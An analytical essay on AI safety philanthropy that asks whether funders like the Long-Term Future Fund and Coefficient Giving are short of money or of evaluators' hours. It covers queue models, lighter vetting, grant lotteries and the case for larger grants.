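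Donations could not easily buy those hours. In December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund still described its five managers as volunteers. After the fund and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, added managers, the shortage shifted from evaluators' hours to money, as the extra evaluators found more to fund. In April 2021, Jonas Vollmer of EA Funds described the Infrastructure Fund's position in a discussion of *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*. Applications had doubled, to 79 in one round. The fund had $1.8 million and expected to want $3 million to $6 million over the year. Vollmer's median guess was a shortfall of $1 million, after allowing for donations that would probably arrive anyway.

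### The shortage of money in 2023

By the summer of 2023, the change was visible across the field. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher with a grant from the LTFF, reported in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that for several years grantmakers had mostly told him they had money left over after funding everyone they found promising, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. His evidence came from casual conversations, but the LTFF's accounts showed the same change.

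Zhang and Parikh (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, calculated that the LTFF would be $4.1 million short over six months. The fund wanted to give away $1 million a month and needed another $200,000 towards running costs. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had stopped giving the fund a fixed amount and would instead add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million, which brought the expected income to $2.1 million.

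The fund was also refusing good proposals after evaluators had examined them. Habryka could name a set of solid grants held up only by a lack of money. Many were for people who had just finished a training programme for AI safety researchers and wanted to continue their projects, and they could not wait long. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the batch of applications he had looked at, far more than the fund could pay for.

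Falling donations were only part of the reason the threshold rose from 2.5 to 2.9. The Long-Term Future Fund said that applications had also become more numerous and better. Before November 2022, when the threshold was 2.0, the fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months. By the summer of 2023, it thought it could have spent that much without lowering the threshold below 2.0.

The fund also considered what it would do with only $100,000 for six months. Many of its managers would probably have quit, and those who stayed would have done better to refer applicants to other funders than to spend much time dividing up the money. When a fund has very little to give, an hour spent evaluating its grants can be worth less than an hour spent on almost anything else in the field.

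Even so, fund managers were also short of time in 2023. Bergal changed the application form that year to warn that the fund was low on capacity, and EA Funds planned to double the number of managers while it was asking donors for money. The two shortages made each other worse. With less money, managers had to compare applications they would once have approved outright, which took time.

The worst of the money shortage passed quickly. By mid-September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's share, and Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. By December 21, according to EA Funds, donors had used up the matching offer. The fund still refused some applications it could have accepted with more money. But while Habryka thought the first $1.3 million was among the best giving opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, in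 August he was unsure whether anything beyond about $2 million was worth giving.

### Rapid growth in 2026

Coefficient gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, and planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Much more may follow when staff at the leading AI companies can sell their shares. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public, people and foundations connected with them could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes.

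The number of evaluators has grown more slowly. Hazell estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide were working full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He said he had low confidence in this figure, which took him 20 minutes to produce. If these people moved $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. He also counted names on archived versions of Coefficient's staff list and found that its programme staff had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

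Hazell had just left Coefficient, after two and a half years as a grantmaker, to join the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder. He wrote that he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar turned down or left in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient had also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking. Muehlhauser said his team would rather have had enough people to do both.

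Hazell saw these signs of a shortage of hours first-hand. Hazell also argued that hours and money are linked, because donors give more when they can see skilled people ready to find and vet projects. If so, a field short of evaluators will also raise less money than it could.

The three main sources for this view are not independent. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs on his own team. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient, the guide's author used to work there, and the guide relies partly on quotations from Muehlhauser and Hazell. The guide discloses the connection and adds that other major funders had told 80,000 Hours the same thing. None of the three sources counts the good proposals that a funder refused for lack of time, which would be the most convincing evidence.

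### The dispute over what is scarce

Scott Alexander, who has occasionally worked as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), asked Muehlhauser why money was going unspent when it was so easy to think of places to send it. Alexander named five well-known AI safety groups that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The SFF takes on part-time evaluators, who direct millions of dollars to groups like these within a month or two. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and he wanted to know if it doesn't so that he could stop supporting the SFF.

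Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss the five groups individually but gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might have room for more money. The group might be trying to rely less on Coefficient. Its extra spending might do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient might have funded it recently and be unable to recheck every grantee every few months. Or the group might be in the queue with nobody free to evaluate it. More staff would help with the queue and the rechecks but wouldn't make a group less dependent on Coefficient or raise the value of its next project. Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

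We can test this answer using the price of an evaluator's hour. Suppose one of the groups could use $10 million now on work that meets Coefficient's bar. If a year's delay reduces the value of that money by 10%, avoiding the delay would be worth $1 million, while 100 hours of investigation at $1,500 an hour would cost $150,000. The group should therefore go to the front of the queue. If groups like this do wait a year, Coefficient probably doubts that the extra work would meet its bar, or the delay reduces the money's value by much less than 10%. In either case, its shortage of evaluators would be less serious than the advertisement suggested.

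Muehlhauser's better answer to the comparison with the SFF was that he expected most of his team's new staff time to be spent working out what the field lacks and finding people to provide it. That takes much more time per dollar granted than judging applications, and as far as he knew, nearly all of the SFF's grants came from applications. Part-time evaluators could therefore do well at choosing among established groups while Coefficient still had too few people to find and fill the field's gaps.

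Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether grantmakers are in short supply. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that there were at least 50 grantmakers, or at most 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker, and many of those only need a renewal. A large share of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and never apply for a grant.

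A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the right comparison is with the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Renewals also involve helping grantees plan and hire. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and answered that if grantmakers can't find enough to fund, that might mean some of them should leave and do the work themselves.

Abramovitch's figures suggest that the argument depends heavily on the field growing. If each of the 1,400 people cost $200,000 a year, the whole field would cost $280 million, less than a third of what Coefficient alone planned to spend on AI in 2026. Funders could not spend the rest just by vetting existing groups more carefully. The field would have to grow much larger or spend far more per person on things like computing power.

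Whether more evaluators would help therefore depends largely on whether active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought this was the key question and had seen no evidence that settled it. Scher's first thought was that if money is plentiful but strong applicants are few, funders should stop hiring and grantmakers should move to other work. Active grantmaking is the main argument against this, but Scher expected it to be very hard. Another commenter, Buhl, who had worked with an incubator for new organisations, thought it was usually better to found one organisation oneself than to persuade others to found a couple, because a vision is difficult to pass on and most people with the talent to carry it out are already busy with something as good.

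The public examples on the other side are encouraging but few. Hazell suggested to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that it start a fellowship to teach practical policy skills. It had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and a grant from Coefficient led it to go ahead. Hazell also cites MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students and their associates at Stanford, and now takes about 100 people at a time. MATS is better evidence for small early grants than for active grantmaking, since the people running it already had the idea. Muehlhauser reported strong results from searching for founders outside his team's network, and Hazell said that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, but outsiders can't check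 either claim.

EA Funds gave a different diagnosis when it launched the Transformative AI Fund in August. It wrote that organisations able to hire people and run projects were scarce, and that good founders were hard to find. Muehlhauser agreed that founders were scarce, but argued that grantmakers could find more of them by spending more time searching. EA Funds put more weight on the fact that someone with a safe job may be unwilling to spend months raising money for an idea that might fail. A quick first grant makes the attempt less risky. Coefficient therefore needs experienced people who can spend weeks on one founder, while the new fund needs people who can reliably assess many small applications.

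Caleb Parikh disagreed more fundamentally. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he wrote that to spend billions well, the field most needed to get better at noticing and acting on important ideas that others had overlooked. He doubted that full-time grantmakers would notice them, because they lose touch with the work they fund, few know any area deeply, and their past commitments make it hard for them to change direction. If he is right, hiring 50 more grantmakers might just lead the field to fund more of what it already funds.

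Stein-Perlman's essay gives this view some support, since it claims that a typical project in the best areas does far more than ten times as much good as one in a mediocre area. If so, moving money to a neglected area does more good than choosing perfectly within a crowded one. But neither Parikh nor Stein-Perlman measured the difference, and noticing a neglected area also takes time. Hazell recalled that about a week of shallow research on a topic nobody on his team had properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities. Parikh's claim was also about spending billions. He wrote in the same essay that dedicated staff were a great benefit for small grants, because somebody has to work through the applications and deal with the operations team.

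The new fund will have such staff, but it started with about $1 million, and EA Funds said it could spend several times as much on good projects. At the LTFF's lifetime average of about $43,000 per grant, $1 million pays for 23 grants. Two full-time evaluators spending 12 hours on each could vet them in under a month. Unless donors give much more, the fund will run out of money long before its evaluators run out of time, whereas Coefficient has money but lacks the people to spend it.

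## Vetting each grant more lightly

When a fund receives more applications than its evaluators have time for, it can spend less time on each one or make applicants wait longer. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did both as its applications roughly quadrupled under Asya Bergal, its chair from 2021 to 2023.

### What the LTFF gave up

The managers had once debated applications with one another, but by 2023 most applications went to a single manager, and Bergal gave a second opinion. She described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and suspected that it had made the job less rewarding.

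Bergal also stopped requiring detailed public reports on the fund's grants, because the managers had more applications than they could handle. A searchable database replaced the reports. She hoped that managers would still publish their reasoning voluntarily, and later said it should have been obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. The reports had helped other people in the field learn how the fund's managers thought, but she cared more about making additional good grants. The successor fund plans to restore some of this reporting, and EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with write-ups of representative grants.

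Rejected applicants got little or no explanation. In replies to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, one applicant said he had been rejected about four times without being given a reason, after spending perhaps 50 hours on the proposals. He planned to apply again, and pointed out that a reason might have led him to improve the application or give up, either of which would have saved the evaluators time. Another reader suggested that evaluators tick a box, such as "substantial chance of doing harm" or "confusing application". A third replied that such comments are quick to write but can make applicants angry, so evaluators have to spend time choosing their words. Sending every rejected applicant a list of the ten most common reasons would avoid most of that work.

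### Why waits grow so steeply

The LTFF's median wait was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, and its all-time average was 54 days. A simple queue model shows how part-time evaluators can fall this far behind without being idle.

Suppose a manager can finish two applications a week on average. Applications arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model, the average time to an answer is 1 / (capacity − arrivals) weeks, where capacity and arrivals are in applications per week.

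| Applications arriving per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 7 days |
| 1.5 | 75% | 14 days |
| 1.75 | 88% | 28 days |
| 1.9 | 95% | 70 days |
| 1.95 | 98% | 140 days |

The wait grows so quickly because a manager can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. The backlog from a busy week disappears within days if the manager has plenty of slack, but it can last for months if they have almost none. If two or more applications arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing until applicants withdraw or the fund changes something.

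Lighter vetting is attractive because the average wait rises steeply as a manager nears full capacity. If 1.9 applications arrive each week and the manager spends a tenth less time on each, the average wait falls from 70 days to 22.

Bergal urged managers to start with applications that looked particularly promising at a glance. In the model, if the manager always takes the best-looking fifth first, those applicants wait about 8 days and everyone else waits about 86. The average stays at 70. This is worthwhile if the manager can identify the best applications at a glance, but a strong applicant who writes badly will wait longer than before.

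A manager at EA Funds blamed many of the longest waits on problems unrelated to the queue, such as a complicated legal question or a bug in the software that tracked applications. The manager also reported that people who had applied to any of the organisation's funds in the previous 90 days had waited 25 days on average. A critic objected that such figures leave out anyone who has been waiting since before the period began. A fund with a few very old applications can therefore look faster than it is.

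Waiting also affects who takes the money. EA Funds notes that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. The applicants with the best alternatives are probably the first to leave.

### Five ways to spend fewer hours

The simplest way to save time is to reject hopeless applications after a quick first read. The LTFF rejected 153 of 825 applications this way in the eleven months to March 2024. If a quick read takes 15 minutes and a typical review takes 3.4 hours, these early rejections saved about 480 hours, or a sixth of the time needed to review every application in full.

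This saving shrinks as the applicants improve. In 2022 Linchuan Zhang guessed that the fund might be rejecting more than half of its applications immediately because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. An EA Funds manager later said that obvious rejections made up less than 10% of the LTFF's applications over a 30-day period. To save more time, evaluators would have to reject applications that merely look weak, and they would wrongly reject some good ones. If a quick read were as reliable as one reviewer's score in the full pool of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, a fund that discarded the worse-looking half of its applications would lose about one in six of the best fifth. A 15-minute read is probably less reliable.

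Evaluators can also save time by first checking for the most likely reason to refuse. Zhang wrote that when the fund seriously considered a project and then rejected it, the usual reason was the applicant's ability or fit with the project. Suppose a 20-minute call to a former supervisor and a three-hour study of the plan would each lead to a refusal three times in ten. Calling first takes about 2.4 hours per application on average, and studying the plan first takes 3.2. The order doesn't change the decisions unless the evaluator treats weak evidence as final. For example, an evaluator might refuse an applicant because of a supervisor's grudge without giving the applicant a chance to respond.

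Relying on familiar people and credentials saves more time. Oliver Habryka estimated that investigating a stranger took 5 to 10 extra hours, and one fund manager agreed that people inside the community, or with credentials that are easy to check, often take much less time to evaluate. But evaluators who rely on familiarity miss good applicants they don't know, and they approve bad grants when they trust a familiar person to do unfamiliar work. The same manager had learned that people generally do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience.

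A fourth approach is to approve small, promising, low-risk grants by default. Zach Stein-Perlman described a version of this in 2026. When a small opportunity comes up, Stein-Perlman first asks whether it resembles something already investigated, then whether somebody else should decide, and finally whether investigating would help with many later opportunities. If none of these applies, Stein-Perlman decides quickly, and approves the grant if it might be great and the worst likely result is wasted money.

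Suppose one in five such applications is worthless, and a five-hour check would catch all of them. For $10,000 grants, the check would save $2,000 per application on average. It would cost $425 if an evaluator's hour is worth $85. If the hour is worth $500, the check would cost $2,500, and the fund should approve every application without it. For $25,000 grants, the check would save $5,000 and be worth doing at either hourly rate. Default approval saves evaluators time but funds more worthless applications, so it suits only the smallest grants or the busiest evaluators. It doesn't suit small grants that could do serious harm, which Stein-Perlman thought were fairly common in AI safety.

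Finally, a fund can pay in stages and do some of the checking after the work has begun. Suppose it receives 100 applications and approves 20. Cutting an hour from every first review saves 100 hours, and a two-hour check on each grantee three months later takes 40. The second check is also better informed because the evaluator can look at results. If the project is failing, the fund keeps the rest of the money. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* makes a similar case on a larger scale, suggesting that spending $1 million now might be worthwhile if it resolved much of the uncertainty about a $10 million opportunity next year.

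Staged payment loses much of its advantage if the fund and the grantee have to negotiate detailed milestones, which could double the evaluation time. Every extra payment also takes staff time. Someone who would have to leave a job may refuse three months' pay with no promise of more, and the fund may mistake a slow start for failure. Staging therefore limits the money lost to false positives but adds some false negatives. It is hardly worth the extra work for a $7,500 grant that lasts four months.

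### Drawing lots among good proposals

Some science funders have replaced the hardest part of review with a lottery. Evaluators decide only whether a proposal is good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from those that pass. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* cites a study in which funders gave fairness as their strongest reason. They also wanted to break deadlocks and shorten panel discussions.

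New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for early research that might transform a field. According to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), three panel members read each short, anonymous proposal and judge whether it is potentially transformative and viable. A proposal enters the draw if at least two of them say yes. The panels did most of the selecting without having to rank proposals. From 2013 to 2019, they rejected 308 of 394 applications, and the draw funded 56 of the other 86.

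Of the 126 applicants who answered a survey, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants, and 40% thought it would be acceptable for other kinds. Three-quarters said it had not changed how long they spent on the application. Liu and colleagues point out that applicants still had to convince a panel first.

The Swiss National Science Foundation allowed its panels to use a lottery for fellowship applications near the funding line. The panels used it for only 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. A lottery used so rarely can't save many hours.

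The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has relied on chance much more. Since 2022 it has awarded its small research grants by lottery among the roughly 60% of applications that pass a quality check. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, in line with their share of applications.

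The total number of applications also rose by about 70%. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes for comparison and found about 500 extra applicants a year. With 70% more applications, assessors save time overall only if they spend at least 41% less on each. The Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but the Academy's announcement gives no figures for their hours. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the funded research will turn out.

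The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) reported that its partial lottery seemed slightly less biased than previous schemes, but that the difference depended heavily on who won the draw. A lottery can't correct bias in the earlier decision about which proposals qualify. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* similarly reports that there isn't very strong evidence that partial lotteries have a large effect.

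A German foundation saved far more by holding the draw before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its programme for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024, 5,792 eligible applicants submitted a summary of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, and that it would have cost €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. About half of the applicants surveyed preferred the lottery, mainly because it meant less work.

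The €13.1 million figure is hypothetical, based on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal. Most of the saving was in applicants' time. A full proposal took an applicant 39 hours and collaborators another 33, whereas the LTFF's form took under an hour, so a draw would save little time for applicants to a fund like the LTFF. The fund would also lose most of its best opportunities, since an outstanding idea in the German draw had less than a 9% chance of getting any further. If a few grants do most of the good, that is a very large loss to accept for saving evaluators' time.

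Drawing lots after review loses less than a pure lottery. Suppose a fund can afford a fifth of its applications and quality is normally distributed. Drawing at random from the top-scoring 40% gives about 69% of the improvement in average quality over a pure lottery that funding the top fifth would give. Funding the top tenth outright and drawing the remaining winners from the next fifth gives about 93%. These percentages don't depend on how accurate the scores are, but when the scores are poor, even funding the top fifth improves little on a pure lottery.

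The second design still requires evaluators to pick out the very best proposals, so it mainly saves them from arguing about the middle group. It also makes small score differences matter at the edges of that group. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which raising one proposal's score by one point increases its chance of selection from zero to one third and reduces two rivals' chances from one half to one third. The paper also found that, in real data from two conferences and the Swiss funder, a one-point change in one review could shift an applicant's chances by more than 30 percentage points.

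They propose that the chance of funding rise linearly with the score, between a low score at which the funder always refuses and a high score at which it always accepts. This would also reduce a problem that *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes, where an equal draw funds one proposal and rejects a clearly better one.

A lottery would be most useful to a small AI safety fund in a fixed round with more acceptable applications than the fund can afford. With a rolling deadline, the fund has no group to draw from, and a fund with money to spare can approve every application above the bar. The managers would still have to check applications for potential serious harm before the draw, and that check can take longer than ranking them.

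### Insiders, exploiters and other funders' rejects

The LTFF's reliance on acquaintances drew criticism as early as 2019. Habryka had written that one applicant's plan seemed good, but that he had no way to assess the person without spending time he didn't have. He thought this probably explained why the round favoured people the managers had already dealt with. A critic suggested that the managers judge proposals without seeing applicants' names, or ask applicants they didn't know a standard set of questions about their achievements.

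A former fund manager raised a similar worry in 2023. The manager had left because of other commitments, and decided against returning partly because they were sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

Science funding offers some evidence that judging people can magnify early advantages. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen et al., 2025) describes a competition in which applicants just above the funding line later won more than twice as much funding as those just below it. It also cites a Canadian comparison in which 13.9% of men's applications and 9.2% of women's succeeded when reviewers focused on the scientist, but the success rates did not differ significantly when reviewers focused on the proposed research.

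Removing names would deprive a fund like the LTFF of information it relies on, because most of its serious rejections depended on who was applying. Anonymous review can also reward people who write well but don't deliver, as Gigerenzer and colleagues note. Asking every stranger the same questions is more promising. It takes some of an evaluator's time, but it lets applicants provide evidence that would otherwise come from a friend's recommendation.

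Stricter rules on conflicts of interest have a similar drawback. Zhang at first withdrew from decisions about anyone with even a slight personal connection, but later concluded that the people with the most connections often knew the most about a case. If they always withdrew, others would need more time to reach a worse decision. Zhang still withdrew over romantic relationships, and usually over shared employment or housing, but disclosed weaker connections without withdrawing. A reader pointed out that a draft EA Funds policy was stricter, with withdrawal as the default for any relationship that could cause significant bias, although under that policy a conflicted evaluation was still considered better than none.

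Light vetting also attracts people who exploit it. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises evaluators to be "somewhat muggable", since a funder that never takes a chance on a stranger's claims will miss great projects. But it warns that people learn from what funders reward. If urgent requests get less scrutiny, applicants will wait until their requests are urgent.

Spot checks help only if those who are caught have something to lose. Suppose a fund approves $10,000 grants by default and thoroughly checks one in ten. A dishonest applicant would gain $9,000 on average, so the penalty for getting caught has to be worth more than $90,000 to deter them. Losing the trust of every AI safety funder might be that bad for someone who wants a career in the field, but it wouldn't hurt an outsider. Default approval is therefore safest for people with reputations to protect, which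 again favours insiders.

Light vetting also makes adverse selection worse, because a less careful funder accepts more of the poor projects that others have refused. Suppose 50 good and 50 poor projects first approach a careful funder, which accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. The other 10 good and 40 poor projects then go to a lighter funder, which accepts 80% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones. It funds 8 good projects and 16 poor ones, so a third of its grants are good. If it had seen all 100 projects first, two-thirds of its grants would have been good.

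In the comments on his post about the shortage of grantmakers, Luke Muehlhauser said he knew of specific information that made him doubt some projects the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. He wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. One reader replied that Coefficient Giving could help by telling the fund which projects these were.

The next funder can ask the earlier one why it turned a project down, but sometimes the reasons are confidential. A refusal is also weaker evidence about a project when the earlier funder is short of time. If Coefficient turned down a proposal because nobody had time to look at it, the next funder learns almost nothing about its quality from the refusal. The next funder needs to know whether anyone investigated the project, as well as what they decided.

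### Whether scarcity has made vetting lighter

The LTFF's records offer rough evidence that managers spent less time on each application as the fund grew. If its five managers each worked 3 to 10 hours a week in 2020, they had between 3.5 and 12 hours for each of that year's 211 applications, compared with about 3.4 hours in the year to March 2023. However, the weekly hours come from Bergal's general description of the job, and nobody recorded how much of that time went on meetings or other work. Bergal saw no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's decisions had declined.

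The evidence for the wider field is weaker. In May 2026 Buhl, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring more grantmakers. Julian Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. He warned that this was a subjective opinion and that he might not see enough of the field to know. He gave no examples or figures for hours spent, and did not say whether a shortage of evaluators was the cause. Funders might also investigate less because they have much more money or expect AI to transform the world very soon.

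According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Lightcone Commons, a newer programme, uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method but aims to make applying and evaluating take less time. A grantmaker at Coefficient said that some renewals go through very quickly, while staff deliberately spend longer on others. Closing Coefficient's open call saved time by reducing the number of proposals to review instead. A funder that is short of evaluators may therefore investigate some grants as thoroughly as before and never look at the rest.

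## Making fewer and larger grants

A funder that has too little time to vet every proposal should favour the grants that do the most good per hour of vetting, rather than per dollar as it would if money were scarce. A $1 million grant takes much less than 40 times as long to vet as a $25,000 one, so this criterion favours large grants.

### Value per dollar and value per hour

Suppose a grant of G dollars does v times as much good per dollar as a grant at the funding bar, and takes h hours to vet. Compared with spending the same money at the bar, it gains G(v − 1). The gain per dollar is v − 1, whatever the size of the grant. The gain per hour is

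G(v − 1) / h

which rises with size unless the hours rise just as fast. The hours have to include time spent on applicants the fund turns down, since it can't find the good ones without reading the others.

In an invented example, a fund's evaluators have 1,000 hours a year. Small grants of $25,000 take 10 hours each to evaluate and do three times as much good per dollar as a grant at the bar. Large grants of $1 million take 40 hours each and do 1.3 times as much. Compared with spending the same money at the bar, a small grant gains $50,000, or $5,000 per hour of evaluation, and a large one gains $300,000, or $7,500 per hour. The table shows the best combination of whole grants for four budgets.

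| Budget | Small grants | Large grants | Hours used | Money unspent | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40 | 0 | 400 | none | $2.0 million |
| $5 million | 92 | 2 | 1,000 | $0.7 million | $5.2 million |
| $15 million | 48 | 13 | 1,000 | $0.8 million | $6.3 million |
| $50 million | 0 | 25 | 1,000 | $25 million | $7.5 million |

With $1 million, the fund runs out of money with 600 hours to spare. With $5 million, it uses all its hours, and each large grant it adds replaces four small ones, for a net gain of $100,000. It stops at two large grants because a third would leave only enough money for 80 small ones. With $50 million, it makes no small grants, although they do far more good per dollar, and half its money still goes unspent. Its gains are less than 50% higher than with $5 million, although its budget is ten times as large.

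Fairly small changes in the assumptions would reverse the hourly ranking. Small grants would rank higher if a large grant took more than 60 hours to vet, if it did less than 1.2 times as much good as the bar, or if small grants did more than four times as much good as the bar. They would also rank higher if the fund could vet each one in under 6 hours and 40 minutes without choosing worse projects. At six hours each, the fund could make 166 small grants and gain $8.3 million, more than it gains from 25 large ones. A fund that can vet small requests quickly and well therefore has less reason to stop making small grants.

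The example also assumes that the fund can find 25 large grants this good. If it could find only ten, the best plan with $50 million would be those ten and 60 small ones. A large grant may also gain no more than a medium-sized one to the same organisation. Suppose the first $500,000 does 1.6 times as much good as the bar and the second $500,000 only matches the bar. The full $1 million averages 1.3 times the bar, but a $500,000 grant would gain just as much for the same hours.

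The table values unspent money as if the fund will eventually spend it on grants that just meet its bar. If a year's delay reduces its value by 10%, the gain rises to $10,000 an hour for large grants but only to $5,250 for small ones. A funder with a lot of idle money and little time to wait therefore has a stronger reason to make large grants.

Renewals can look even better. A $1 million renewal that does only 1.1 times as much good as a grant at the bar gains $10,000 an hour if an evaluator can approve it in ten hours, compared with $7,500 for the better large grant to a newcomer. A busy funder who chose grants by gain per hour could spend years renewing adequate organisations and never find better ones. But not every renewal is quick. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replying to Muehlhauser's post, described a colleague who worked closely with the grantee Heron AI Security on a list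 of pressing problems in information security. Heron's new programmes address some of those problems.

Some funders can give away more money without doing more vetting. Evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) draw a curve for each organisation, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. If more money arrives, the same curves determine where it goes. SFF expected to give away $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round and recommended $34.33 million.

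But the curves are only as good as the evaluators' knowledge of the applicants. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a preliminary filter, and that each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, had evaluated many of the applicants before, and still felt short of time. With so little time, evaluators will find it much easier to draw a confident curve for an established organisation than for an applicant they don't know.

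### Why Coefficient closed an open call

Scarce hours don't always push funders towards the grants that take the least work per dollar. Renewals and good applications take the least, but Coefficient's AI governance team did something closer to the opposite of concentrating on them.

The team had been inviting proposals on subjects including technical standards, international agreements and law. Coefficient Giving's page for the call, *Request for Proposals*, describes a process that was already designed to save time. Applicants first filled in a form that was meant to take an hour, and staff aimed to answer within three weeks, usually without feedback. Only promising applicants went on to write a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. The team warned on the page that it might have to pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate submissions. The team closed the call on January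 25, 2026, and said it would put more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the team, had listed some of those gaps in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. They included software to help AI companies detect and block attempts to steal their models, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology for verifying international treaties. Funders were not receiving promising applications for most such projects, so faster reviews would not have helped, and staff had to look for founders themselves.

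Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defended this use of time in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He wrote that creating a grantee takes far more work per dollar at the beginning, but the new organisation can later put much more money to use. For many of Coefficient's best grants, he said, there was nothing to fund until staff recruited a founder, and then the grant was far above its bar for funding. Berger accepted that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 as a result, and said he would choose longer-term growth if he had to.

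The hourly ranking can account for this reasoning if it covers several years. Suppose it takes 300 hours to find a founder and help start an organisation, which then receives $1 million in its first year, $3 million in its second and $5 million in its third. Each renewal takes 20 hours, and all the money does 1.5 times as much good as money granted at the bar. The funder gains less than $1,700 per hour in the first year, but about $13,000 per hour over all three years.

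A large grant from the earlier example, with two 20-hour renewals of the same size, would gain about $11,000 an hour over the same period. Searching for a founder is a better use of time only if it succeeds more than five times in six. If the new organisation also received $10 million in a fourth year, succeeding two times in five would be enough. Active grantmaking can be worth the time, but mainly when the organisations it creates grow large, and Coefficient has not published how often its searches succeed. One that grew is Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and still funds (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

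Another Coefficient team, which funds technical AI safety research, was also under pressure to give away more, and relied on an open call. It published a detailed list of the research it wanted and changed its approval process to move faster. According to Coefficient Giving, the call helped the team raise its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The difference is probably that plenty of researchers could take up a question from a published list, while few people were ready to start an organisation for verifying treaties.

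The shortage of hours also hurt active grantmaking. Hazell, who worked on the governance team, recalled that promising ideas for new projects came up regularly but nobody had time to explore them. He also described how evaluators can get more out of an application they already have, for example by asking for a budget that expands one part of the plan or by encouraging the applicant to be more ambitious. This makes a grant larger for a few extra hours of work, without the funder having to find anyone new.

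### How large the grants are

First grants through Coefficient Giving's governance call were usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and Coefficient said that other funders should ideally support anything smaller. Applicants with smaller projects could still apply if other funders had rejected them. This rule saved time, but it also meant that most of the small proposals Coefficient received through the call had already been rejected elsewhere. The team considered both the money a project needed and the time it would take from evaluators or collaborators.

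Other programmes accept a wider range of grant sizes. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers, puts the average grant from Coefficient's capacity-building programme at around $300,000, but the programme also makes small grants to individuals. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million in 2023. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project from more than 800 applications, and saved time by asking only 101 applicants for a full proposal. The project and its partners had £27 million available, so the average grant was at most £450,000.

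| Funder or programme | Size of grants |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, year to March 2023 | about $34,600 on average |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically below $150,000 |
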